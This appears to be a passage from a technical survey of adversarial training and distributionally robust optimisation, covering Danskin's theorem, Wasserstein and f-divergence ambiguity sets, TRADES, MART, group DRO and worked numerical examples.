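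The collapse has no agreed explanation. Pan argues that θ drifts in directions that barely change the training loss. Between the averaged parameters and the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its initial value. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. Both accounts can be true, since the first describes how the parameters move and the second describes what the network has learned to recognise.

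### Learning to generate the worst distribution

Every method so far runs a new search for each image. The alternative is to train a second network to represent a transport map T, which sends each input x to an attacked input T(x). The attacked inputs together form the worst-case distribution. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) likewise describes the inner maximisation as constructing a distribution from which one can draw new samples.

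Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train the classifier and the map together. They store a current worst point vᵢ for each training example and repeat three steps for each batch:

1. Move each vᵢ by one step of penalised gradient ascent.
2. Update θ to lower the loss at the stored points.
3. Train the map to send xᵢ close to vᵢ by reducing ‖T(xᵢ) − vᵢ‖².

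The stored points carry over from one pass to the next, so the method does not have to restart the ascent after every change in θ. On a regression problem with 200 points in the plane, it reached the same solution as a method that solved the inner problem almost completely each time, using 751 rounds of input gradients instead of 1,078.

For images, they moved points in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the image. They used 1,000 training images from MNIST and 2,000 from CIFAR-10. The map also worked on test images, gradually changing digits and objects into ones that the classifier assigned to another class. Such changes are useful for stress tests, but if a 3 has really become an 8, robust training should not teach the network to keep calling it a 3. Cheng and colleagues prove convergence to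 points where the gradients are small, which need not be the worst distribution.

A learned map can also reduce the computation needed for the direct search. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces* (2024), learned maps provided good starting points for gradient ascent on features extracted from CIFAR-10 images. The map alone may miss the most harmful move for a particular image because it uses the same parameters for every input. Adding gradient ascent avoids this weakness.

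Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues train a network whose output is a convex function of its input and use the gradient of that function as the transport map T. A theorem of Rockafellar guarantees that exchanging destinations between inputs cannot reduce the total squared distance. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, this method gave the strongest robustness overall. Multi-start particle ascent was competitive with existing distributionally robust methods.

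Wen and Yang's method uses a diffusion model to generate a worst-case distribution without moving individual examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) argues that a good ambiguity set should include inputs outside the training sample, stay realistic and be possible to search. *3D-Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of set to models that make decisions as well as predictions. Because such a set has no fixed limit on how far any one example may move, it is better suited to natural shifts than to an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

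## Training the network on the worst inputs

Adversarial training searches for high-loss inputs within the ordinary training loop. Each update first changes the inputs to increase the loss, then changes the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed inputs.

### The training loop

With a penalty γ and a transport cost c, the loop of Sinha and colleagues looks like this when it runs on small batches:

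```
initialise θ
repeat
    draw a batch of training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ)
    for each example in the batch
        z ← xᵢ
        repeat K times
            z ← z + η · gradient in z of [ℓ(θ; z, yᵢ) − γ · c(z, xᵢ)]
        zᵢ* ← z
    g ← batch average of the gradient in θ of ℓ(θ; zᵢ*, yᵢ)
    θ ← θ − learning rate · g
until training ends
```

For a pointwise attack with a hard limit δ, replacing the ascent line with a PGD step and its projection turns the loop into the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. With K = 0, the loop is ordinary training.

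The computation of g treats zᵢ* as fixed, although zᵢ* depends on θ through the network gradients used in each ascent step. Differentiating through all K steps would take much more memory and computation, and under the right conditions it would give the same g.

### Why the gradient can ignore how the worst input moves

In the earlier example, the loss is az²/2, with a in place of θ, the data point is 1, the cost is half the squared distance, and γ = 2. The worst point is 2/(2 − a) and the robust surrogate is a/(2 − a). At a = 1, the worst point is 2 and the surrogate is 1. If a rises to 1.01, the worst point moves to 2.0202 and the surrogate rises to 1.0202. Leaving the point at 2 gives 1.02, an error of only 0.0002. The error is this small because the penalised loss is flat at its maximum, so a small change in the point hardly changes the loss.

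A worst input at the edge of a hard limit is usually not at a flat point, so this case needs a different argument. If we hold z fixed at the current worst input and vary θ, the worst-case loss is never below the loss at z, and the two are equal at the current θ. They therefore touch there without crossing, so if both are smooth at that point, they have the same slope.

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, makes this precise. Suppose that the allowed set is closed and bounded, and that the loss and its gradient in θ are continuous in both θ and z. If θ moves in a direction v, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

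the maximum, over all worst inputs z, of v · (gradient in θ of ℓ(θ; z))

If there is only one worst input, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at that input. Mądry and colleagues used this result to justify their training method. They noted that its assumptions do not hold exactly, because rectified linear units and max-pooling are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, but the adversarial loss still fell consistently in their experiments.

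### When there are several worst inputs

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary that the gradient at any one worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample, showing that a step against that gradient can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

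Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a short example in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θ·u, where the adversary chooses u between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every u is a maximiser, and for u = 1 the gradient with respect to θ is 1. A step against this gradient makes θ negative and so raises the worst-case loss.

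In that example θ is already at the minimum, so no direction could have helped. With two parameters, a step can go wrong even though a better direction exists. Suppose that the adversary has two choices, A and B, with losses

A: 1 + 3θ₁ + θ₂  B: 1 − 2θ₁ + θ₂

At θ = (0, 0) the two are tied. Lowering θ₂ alone would reduce both losses. The training loop instead picks one of the two, say A, and follows its gradient (3, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes like this:

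| Step | Input used | θ after the step | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | A | (−0.3, −0.1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | B | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B | (0.1, −0.3) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | A | (−0.2, −0.4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | B | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first step raises the worst-case loss by half. By the fifth, the errors in θ₁ have cancelled and the loss has fallen to 0.5. Danskin's formula also allows averaging the gradients of several worst inputs so that each step lowers the loss at all of them. Here, weights of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B give an average of (0, 1), and after five such steps the loss also reaches 0.5, without rising first.

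Ties for the highest loss are probably common in trained networks, because training lowers the highest peak until another one is level with it. Cevher reports that PGD searches from different random starts end at clearly different perturbations of the same image, with similar losses far above the loss on the unaltered image.

Latorre and colleagues propose an update called Danskin's descent direction, based on the correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it was more stable than PGD training and increased robustness faster early on. But PGD training still gave better results for networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, which rescales activations using batch statistics. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this. One possible reason, based on the zigzag in the table, is that a single bad step does little harm if later steps correct it.

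### When the search misses the worst input

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that even the general version of Danskin's theorem, which allows kinks, requires at least one exact maximiser. The gradient at any other point may be useless, or even zero.

The loss from the first section shows how. Put a trainable number a in front of its second term:

max(0, x) + a · max(0, −x − 0.5)

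With a = 5, a training input of 0.1 and δ = 1, the worst input is −0.9, where the loss is 2. The gradient with respect to a is 0.4 there, so training should lower a. But gradient ascent from 0.1 moves right and stops at 1.1, where the second term and its gradient with respect to a are both zero. Training therefore never changes a, and the worst-case loss stays at 2, although lowering a to 2.75 would have reduced it to 1.1.

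Danskin's theorem also may not apply when the adversary chooses distributions instead of points, because it requires a compact set and a set of distributions may not be compact. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) trains against a distribution of perturbations around each input, so it adds assumptions to justify the same procedure of solving the inner problem first and then updating θ. Each input still has its own adversary, so inputs do not share a budget as they do in a Wasserstein ball of finite order.

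### Convergence when the inner problem has one peak

A penalty γ above the loss's curvature L in the input leaves only one peak, so there are no ties or false peaks. For this case, Sinha and colleagues prove that the loop converges. Let the cost be half the squared Euclidean distance, and write m = γ − L. Their proof also needs a bound M on how fast the gradient in θ changes as the input moves, and on how fast the gradient in the input changes as θ moves. It has three steps:

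1. The worst input moves by at most M/m when θ moves by 1, so it cannot jump from one peak to another.
2. The surrogate is therefore smooth in θ, with curvature at most L_φ = L_θ + M²/m, where L_θ is the curvature of the ordinary loss in θ.
3. Stochastic gradient descent on a smooth function converges at a known rate, even if the function is not convex.

Let σ² bound the variance of the gradient from one example, let Δ be the gap between the starting value of the objective and its lowest value, and let ε be the most by which the inner search falls short of the maximum. After T updates with a suitable learning rate, the squared gradient norm of the objective, averaged over the updates, is at most

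σ · √(8 · L_φ · Δ / T) + 2M²ε/m

The first term shrinks like 1/√T, the same rate as in ordinary non-convex training. The second does not shrink with T, because it comes from the imperfect search. A shortfall of ε puts the computed point up to √(2ε/m) from the peak, which changes the gradient by up to M√(2ε/m). The second term is the square of this bound. With M = 10 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.02 if m = 100, but 2 if m = 1. A careful search therefore matters much more when the penalty is only just above the curvature.

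The theorem guarantees small gradients, which can also occur far from the best network. If the loss is convex in θ, the loop approaches the best solution, again at a rate of 1/√T, but the loss of a deep network is not convex in θ.

Other results restrict the network and the data instead of the radius. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove that adversarial training converges for two-layer networks of any width if a linear classifier can separate the classes. Their attack reflects the training loss through the origin, replacing ℓ(m), where m is the margin, with −ℓ(−m). For the logistic loss, the reflected function is steep for inputs that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin and nearly flat for inputs that it already misclassifies. The rectified loss in the previous section also gives the attack no further gain once an image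 is misclassified.

### What Sinha and colleagues found

Sinha and colleagues first trained small networks on points in the plane, with one class inside a circle and the other outside it. The inner class made up 70% of the data, so the worst distribution mostly pushed inner points outwards, and robust training moved the decision boundary outwards in response. The boundary was close to a circle with exponential linear units but lopsided with rectified linear units, for which the theory gives no guarantee.

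"Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training" tests its method on MNIST, using a network with three convolutional layers and exponential linear units. It sets γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image, or about 0.37, and uses the full squared distance as the cost. The paper compares its method with ordinary training and with three forms of adversarial training: one gradient step, repeated steps, and PGD. For a fair comparison, it gives the other methods the radius that its own method reached on the training data. All the iterative methods take 15 steps.

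Every network classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly, so the methods differed clearly only under attack. All the adversarially trained networks resisted PGD better than the ordinary one did, and the penalised method gave the lowest error under both Euclidean and max-norm attacks. For the same attack penalty, the average distance that attacks moved the test images differed between methods by orders of magnitude. This distance was smallest for the network trained with the penalised method, which means that its loss was flattest around those images.

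When Sinha and colleagues halved γ to allow larger perturbations, the share of training examples with a strongly concave inner problem fell from 98% to below 90%, and the differences between the methods became less clear. The penalised method matched or beat the others against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones, especially in the max norm. Its training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is similar to other forms of adversarial training.

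The same loop can train an agent to act. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart, the adversary changed the next state to reduce the agent's future reward, with a penalty for larger changes. Sinha and colleagues then tested the robust agent and an ordinary one under altered physics. Episodes were capped at 400 steps, and both agents lasted about that long in the original simulation. With a pole twice as heavy, the robust agent lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary one 150. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 399 and 190. These tests changed the whole environment instead of attacking the agent at each step, which is closer to the shift in distribution that the theory describes.

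The MNIST results did not hold for larger networks. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results with the original small network. With a different convolutional network and a max-norm limit of 0.3, however, the method reached only 27.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 94.0% for PGD training. This limit is far above the small radii for which the method has guarantees, and Sinha and colleagues designed the method for Euclidean moves. On CIFAR-10, the results depended strongly on the penalty γ. One setting gave 83.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 39.8% under AutoAttack. A lower penalty gave 71.6% and 45.2%. PGD training reached only 42.5% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was almost 15 points higher than with the lower penalty.

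### TRADES and MART

PGD training asks the network to give the right label at the worst input. TRADES instead asks it to give nearly the same answer at the original input x and the perturbed input x′, and handles correctness separately:

cross-entropy at x + β · the maximum, over x′ within δ of x, of KL(p′, p)

Here p and p′ are the network's class probabilities at x and x′, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The adversary searches for the x′ at which the prediction changes most, without using the label.

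MART uses a similar penalty but multiplies it by 1 minus the probability of the right class at x. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.95, the image gets a weight of 0.05, while a probability of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.7. Training therefore concentrates on images that the network classifies poorly. MART also adds −log(1 − q) to the cross-entropy at x, where q is the highest probability of any wrong class.

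Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and the network gives the classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at x, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 at x′. The divergence is 0.4 log(0.4/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = 0.234. The TRADES loss with β = 6, a common setting, is 0.357 + 6 × 0.234 = 1.76. The MART loss with β = 5, also a common setting, is 0.580 + 5 × 0.3 × 0.234 = 0.93.

### Writing them as Wasserstein problems

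The robust risk in the earlier sections depends only on the distribution of the perturbed data. The TRADES and MART losses also depend on which original input each perturbed input came from. For example, if an adversary swaps two images with the same label, the data distribution and the robust risk stay the same, but the TRADES penalty can be large because it compares the network's predictions on each image and its replacement.

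Bui and colleagues solve this by storing two copies of each input, (x, x, y). The adversary may move the first copy at the usual cost, but moving the second copy or changing the label has infinite cost. Each perturbed example is then a triple (x′, x, y), from which one can compute the loss of PGD training, TRADES or MART. Bai and colleagues, in their 2025 study, write the same idea as a maximum over couplings:

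minimise over θ the maximum, over couplings with (average of ‖x′ − x‖ᵖ) ≤ δᵖ, of the average of J(θ; x, x′, y)

where J is the chosen loss. At infinite order this is the usual pointwise method. At order 2 it becomes a distributional version of that method, in which the images share a budget.

Bui and colleagues prove the link to pointwise training by using a different cost, which equals the distance up to δ and is infinite beyond it. By duality, the robust risk is the infimum over γ of γδ plus the average over images of the largest J − γ · distance. Every allowed distance is at most δ, so for any positive γ this sum is at least the pointwise loss. The sum approaches the pointwise loss as γ goes to zero, so the robust risk and the pointwise loss are equal. The best γ is zero in the limit because the hard limit on each image already keeps the average move within δ.

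For training, Bui and colleagues replace the hard limit with a cost that stays finite beyond δ but grows faster there. They move the input back with a gradient step on this cost instead of a projection. After each batch, they raise γ if the average cost exceeds δ and lower it otherwise. The table gives their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with δ = 8/255.

| Method | Unaltered images | PGD, 200 steps | AutoAttack |
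|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4% | 46.0% | 42.5% |
| PGD training, soft limit | 86.4% | 48.9% | 44.8% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 51.9% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, soft limit | 84.4% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| MART | 81.9% | 53.3% | 48.2% |
| MART, soft limit | 80.1% | 54.1% | 49.1% |

The soft limit helped against attacks in all three cases. The gains for TRADES and MART under AutoAttack are hard to distinguish from chance, since that test used 1,000 images and a gain of 0.8 or 0.9 points is eight or nine images. On all 10,000 test images with a larger network, the soft limit added 0.9 points to PGD training and 0.6 to TRADES.

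The soft limit allows slightly larger perturbations. By the end of training, 78% of the pixel values had changed by more than 0.031, though none exceeded that limit by more than 10%. The larger radius accounts for about a quarter of the 2.9-point gain, since PGD training with a hard limit of 0.034 reached only 46.7% accuracy under PGD.

The biggest differences appeared on MNIST when the attack exceeded the training limit of 0.3. At 0.375, replacing the hard limit with the soft one raised accuracy from 6.8% to 79.2% for PGD training and from 5.8% to 95.1% for TRADES. Networks trained with a hard limit can apparently be robust up to that limit and fail just beyond it.

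These experiments provide little evidence about robustness to a shared budget, because every attack was pointwise. γ also tended to fall to zero during training, so the gains may come mainly from searching without a sharp boundary, and less from the Wasserstein penalty.

### Fine-tuning against a distributional attack

Bai and colleagues did test against a shared budget. They took five networks from RobustBench that already resisted pointwise attacks and trained them for up to 20 more epochs on the order-2 version of TRADES, with β = 6 and δ = 8/255 in the max norm. Before this fine-tuning, they either added a little noise to all the parameters or reset the last layer and trained only that layer. They used 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 10,000 for validation.

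| Original network | Unaltered images | Pointwise attack | Order-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (Zhang, 2019) | 84.9 → 83.7% | 57.05 → 59.99% | 42.99 → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | 86.5 → 85.4% | 60.1 → 62.1% | 43.8 → 53.4% |
| Gowal, 2020 (extra real images) | 89.5 → 85.9% | 66.4 → 63.4% | 51.0 → 52.1% |
| Cui, 2023 (20 million synthetic images) | 92.2 → 88.9% | 70.9 → 68.7% | 53.2 → 58.0% |
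| Wang, 2023 (20 million synthetic images) | 92.4 → 91.5% | 70.6 → 69.2% | 52.1 → 55.9% |

Accuracy under the distributional attack rose for all five networks. The two trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images also became more robust to pointwise attacks. The three trained on extra data lost 1.4 to 3.1 points of accuracy under pointwise attacks, probably because fine-tuning on a small data set undid some of what they had learned from the large one. All five lost accuracy on unaltered images. Bai and colleagues suggest training from scratch on a combination of the pointwise and distributional objectives, but they did not try this because of the computation it would need.

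The best fine-tuning method depended on the network. Training only the last layer made the original TRADES network less robust under both attacks, with robustness of at best 41.8% under the order-2 attack, but it was the better choice for the two networks with synthetic data.

The improvement in pointwise robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. Bai and colleagues measured it with 20 steps of PGD, and stronger attacks find more errors. The original TRADES network's accuracy is about 57% under PGD but about 53% under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues also compared each network only with the same network before the extra training. A comparison with 20 more epochs of ordinary TRADES would separate the effect of the shared budget from that of further training.

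### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Long runs of adversarial training often lead to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on new ones. Unlike a network that has undergone catastrophic overfitting, the network resists PGD on the training images, but only part of that resistance carries over to other images.

The usual remedy is early stopping. The trainer sets some images aside, attacks them after each epoch, and keeps the parameters with the highest accuracy under attack. Choosing the epoch on the test images instead would make the reported robustness too high. Accuracy on unaltered images can keep improving while robustness declines, so it is unreliable for choosing the epoch. Attacking 1,000 validation images with 20 PGD steps adds only about 4% to the computation for an epoch that trains on 50,000 images with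 ten steps each. Bai and colleagues chose the best epoch this way, using the order-2 attack.

Early stopping limits the damage from robust overfitting but does not remove the cause. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, connect robust overfitting with zero-sum training, in which the network minimises the same loss that the adversary maximises. Because the input with the highest cross-entropy may still be classified correctly, their adversary does not use cross-entropy. For each wrong class, it searches for the input that most increases that class's score relative to the right one, then keeps the most successful of these inputs. The network still minimises cross-entropy at that input.

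Cevher shows learning curves for this method and for PGD training, both with ten attack steps. The new method shows no robust overfitting. It needs a separate search for every wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10.

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* looks for the cause in the parameter update. The gradients with respect to θ are larger and vary more between examples than in ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The paper's method limits each example's contribution to the batch gradient, which also reduces robust overfitting. The two explanations are compatible because the first concerns the choice of inputs and the second concerns how the optimiser uses them.

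### Perturbing the embeddings of a language model

Words are discrete, so gradient ascent cannot change them in small steps. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Adversarial training for text usually perturbs these embeddings and otherwise follows the same loop. A perturbed embedding may not correspond to any word, so robustness to these perturbations may not protect against attacks that replace or misspell words.

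*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested this on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. It compared PGD training, Danskin's descent direction and ASCC, which perturbs each word within a region spanned by the embeddings of its synonyms. All three limit the perturbation of each text separately, so they are pointwise methods without a distributional ambiguity set.

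All three seemed to help at first because the networks had become extremely overconfident, which disrupted the attacks. An attack on text tries changes and keeps those that lower the probability of the right class. Suppose the right class has a score of 50 and the wrong one 0. The computer rounds the probability of the right class to exactly 1. If changing a word lowers the right class's score to 40, the probability still rounds to 1, so the attack discards the change even though it narrowed the gap between the scores.

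Dividing all the scores by a constant, the temperature, solves the problem without changing which class scores highest. At a temperature of 20, the probability in the example falls from 0.92 to 0.88. The study chose the temperature on unaltered validation texts, searched for attacks on the rescaled network, then tested them on the original. TextFooler replaces words with similar ones, and DeepWordBug changes characters.

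| Training | Unaltered texts | TextFooler | TextFooler, rescaled | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| Danskin's descent direction | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 54.3% | 15.1% | 67.4% | 26.8% |

The ordinary, PGD and ASCC runs also normalised the gradients during training. Even the ordinary network looked fairly robust until the attack rescaled its scores. After rescaling, none of the three methods beat ordinary training against TextFooler, and they gained at most six points against DeepWordBug.

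Dividing the scores by 200 during ordinary training was simpler and worked better. It forced the network to push the scores of the two classes farther apart. Against rescaled attacks, it raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by one point. The experiments used encoder models, which read a text and classify it, so they do not show whether the larger models that generate text have the same problem.

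## Searching over example weights and groups

With an f-divergence ball around the training data, the inner maximisation changes the weights of the examples and leaves the inputs unchanged. It usually has an exact solution that a computer can find almost instantly, unlike the search for the worst-case image in adversarial training. It is much less clear whether training on those weights produces a better network.

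### The worst weights under a Kullback–Leibler penalty

Suppose four training examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, which average 0.65. The adversary chooses weights qᵢ that add up to 1 and pays t per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. For n examples, it maximises

Σ qᵢℓᵢ − t · Σ qᵢ log(n · qᵢ)

Moving a tiny amount of probability from example i to example j raises the first sum by ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ per unit moved and raises the penalty by t(log qⱼ − log qᵢ). At the maximum the two must be equal, because otherwise another small move would pay. Hence log qⱼ − log qᵢ = (ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ)/t for every pair, and

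qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/t) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ/t)

The penalty coefficient t acts as a temperature. At t = 1, the four exponentials are 1.11, 1.22, 1.35 and 7.39, so the last example gets a weight of 0.67 and the weighted loss is 1.40. At t = 0.5 its weight rises to 0.92 and the weighted loss to 1.86. At t = 10 the weights are nearly equal and the weighted loss is 0.71. Subtracting the penalty at t = 1 leaves 1.02, which is the smooth maximum t · log(mean of exp(ℓᵢ/t)) from the discussion of Sinkhorn sets. If the modeller sets a hard limit on the divergence instead of a penalty, a binary search finds the matching temperature.

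The formula needs the current loss of every training example, which would take a pass through the whole data set at each update. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) avoid this by storing the last loss computed for each example. They draw each batch with probabilities from the formula, so high-loss examples appear more often, and then update the stored losses of the examples in the batch. If an example's stored loss was 1.0 and its new loss is 1.5, it was drawn too rarely, so an optional correction multiplies its gradient by exp(0.5), about 1.65, at t = 1. The multiplier is kept within fixed limits so that training stays stable. The method adds one stored number per example and very little computation. In brain tumour segmentation, it reduced the interquartile range of the accuracy scores by 2% for two tumour regions.

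### CVaR and the chi-square ball

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of the losses. It is also a robust risk. The ambiguity set contains all weights that are no larger than 1/(αn), so the adversary puts as much weight as it can on the highest losses and none on the rest. For the worst half of the four examples, the limit is 0.5 and the CVaR is (2.0 + 0.3)/2 = 1.15. An equivalent formula turns CVaR into a minimum over a single number η:

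CVaR = the minimum, over η, of η + (1/α) · the average of max(0, ℓᵢ − η)

With α = 0.5 and η = 0.3, only the last loss exceeds η, and the formula gives 0.3 + 2 × 1.7/4 = 1.15.

The chi-square version limits the average of (n · qᵢ − 1)² to some κ. As long as no weight reaches zero, the worst weights rise linearly with the loss:

n · qᵢ = 1 + √κ · (ℓᵢ − average loss)/(standard deviation of the losses)

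The robust risk is the average loss plus √κ times the standard deviation, so training on it penalises uneven losses. The four losses have an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.78, so with κ = 0.25 the robust risk is 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 1.04.

| Set of weights | Weights on 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Chi-square limit of 0.25 | 0.16, 0.18, 0.19, 0.47 | 1.04 |
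| CVaR of the worst half | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Kullback–Leibler, temperature 1 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.67 | 1.40 |

These sets can protect unlabelled groups. If a group contains at least a fraction α of the n examples, spreading all the weight equally over its members keeps each weight within the limit of 1/(αn), so the group's average loss cannot exceed the CVaR at level α. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the trainer needs to know only the size of the smallest group, which is useful when data on race or sex are missing. The protection is cautious, because the examples with the highest losses may not resemble any real group.

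### Group DRO

If the examples do have group labels, the worst mixture of groups puts all its weight on the one with the highest loss, but switching to that group at every update can make training unstable. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, shift the weights gradually. Their method, group DRO, multiplies the weight of each group g by an exponential of its current loss L_g and then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

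new q_g ∝ q_g · exp(ν · L_g)

Here ν is a step size. With group losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, equal starting weights and ν = 1, one update gives weights of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49. If the losses stayed the same, five updates would give 0.03, 0.05 and 0.93. In training, however, the larger weight on the third group makes its loss fall. Each update multiplies the previous weights, so a group's weight depends on all its past losses, and a single unusual batch has little effect.

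The algorithm alternates between updating q and θ, and scales each example's gradient by the weight of its group. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For losses convex in θ, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error after T updates shrinks like 1/√T, but the theorem does not cover deep networks.

### Why small batches underestimate the worst case

Computing the worst weights separately within each batch biases the estimate. The CVaR of the worst quarter of the four losses is 2.0, the loss of the last example alone. In a batch of two, the worst quarter is less than one example, so the estimate is the larger of the two losses. Three of the six possible pairs contain the last example and give 2.0, while the others give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 1.13, little more than half the true value. If the same example can appear twice in a batch, the average is only 1.01.

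The adversary loses strength because it can no longer move weight from one batch to another, just as a Wasserstein adversary does when every batch has the same budget. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the batch estimate is never too high on average and bound how low it can be. For losses between 0 and B and batches of m independent draws, the bounds are as follows, up to constant factors:

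| Robust risk | Largest bias |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | B/√(αm), and never more than B |
| Chi-square limit κ | B · √((1 + κ) · log(m)/m) |
| Chi-square penalty with price t | B²/(tm) |

The CVaR bound depends on αm, the number of examples in the batch that count. With α = 0.01 and m = 256, αm is about 2.6, so the bound is 0.62B. A batch a hundred times as large lowers it to 0.06B. These bounds are nearly the best possible if every loss is either 0 or B. If the losses are spread out smoothly, the bias shrinks like 1/m for all three.

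There are several remedies. For CVaR, the trainer can treat η as one more trainable number and minimise the formula above over θ and η together. The objective is then an ordinary average, so its batch gradients have no bias. Levy and colleagues also adapt multilevel Monte Carlo, which corrects small batches with an occasional large one:

1. Draw a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on up to a maximum.
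2. Draw 2^J · m₀ examples. Compute the robust gradient on all of them and subtract the average of the robust gradients on the two halves.
3. Divide this difference by the probability of level J and add it to the robust gradient from a batch of m₀.

On average, the result equals the gradient from the largest batch, because the corrections add up to the difference between the smallest-batch and largest-batch gradients. With m₀ = 10 and a largest batch of 1,280, the method uses 80 examples per step on average. But dividing by small probabilities makes the gradients noisy, and in the experiments ordinary batches of a suitable size worked better.

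Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet photographs and a mixture of handwritten and typed digits. The bias was negligible for almost every batch size above 10, far smaller than the bounds allow. The exception was the chi-square limit on the digits. Processing the whole data set at each step took 9 to 36 times as much work as using batches of 50 to 5,000. On the digits, robust training reduced the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% with almost no effect on the average. On ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about four percentage points, while average accuracy fell by about one.

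### When reweighting leaves the best classifier unchanged

A more fundamental objection is that, in classification, robust training over an f-divergence ball can return the same classifier as ordinary training. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves this for classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let e be a classifier's ordinary error rate.

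1. All misclassified examples have the same loss, and so do all correctly classified ones. Averaging the weights within each of these two sets leaves the weighted error unchanged. Because f is convex, it also cannot increase the divergence. The adversary can therefore multiply the probability of every misclassified example by the same number s and lose nothing.
2. The robust error is then e · s, and the largest allowed s depends only on e and the limit on the divergence. It makes no difference which examples the classifier gets wrong.
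3. The robust error rises with e. If there are more errors, the adversary can give them the same total weight with a smaller s, which uses less divergence. It can spend the remainder on increasing their weight further.

For the chi-square ball, a classifier with ordinary error e has robust error e + √(κe(1 − e)), until this reaches 1. With κ = 0.25, an ordinary error of 10% becomes a robust error of 25%, and 20% becomes 40%. Both measures rank classifiers in the same order, so choosing a regularisation strength by robust error on validation data gives the same answer as choosing it by ordinary error.

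In practice, networks train on a smooth loss instead of classification error. For binary classifiers, including deep networks, Hu and colleagues show that any point where reweighted training can settle is also a point where ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle. For example, minimising t · log(mean of exp(ℓᵢ/t)) is the same as minimising the mean of exp(ℓᵢ/t). For t = 1 and the logistic loss ℓ = log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, exp(ℓ) is 1 + exp(−m), which is the exponential loss plus a constant. Robust training with the logistic loss is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with the exponential loss. An example with a margin of −5 has a logistic loss of 5 but an exponential loss of 148, so one such example can dominate training.

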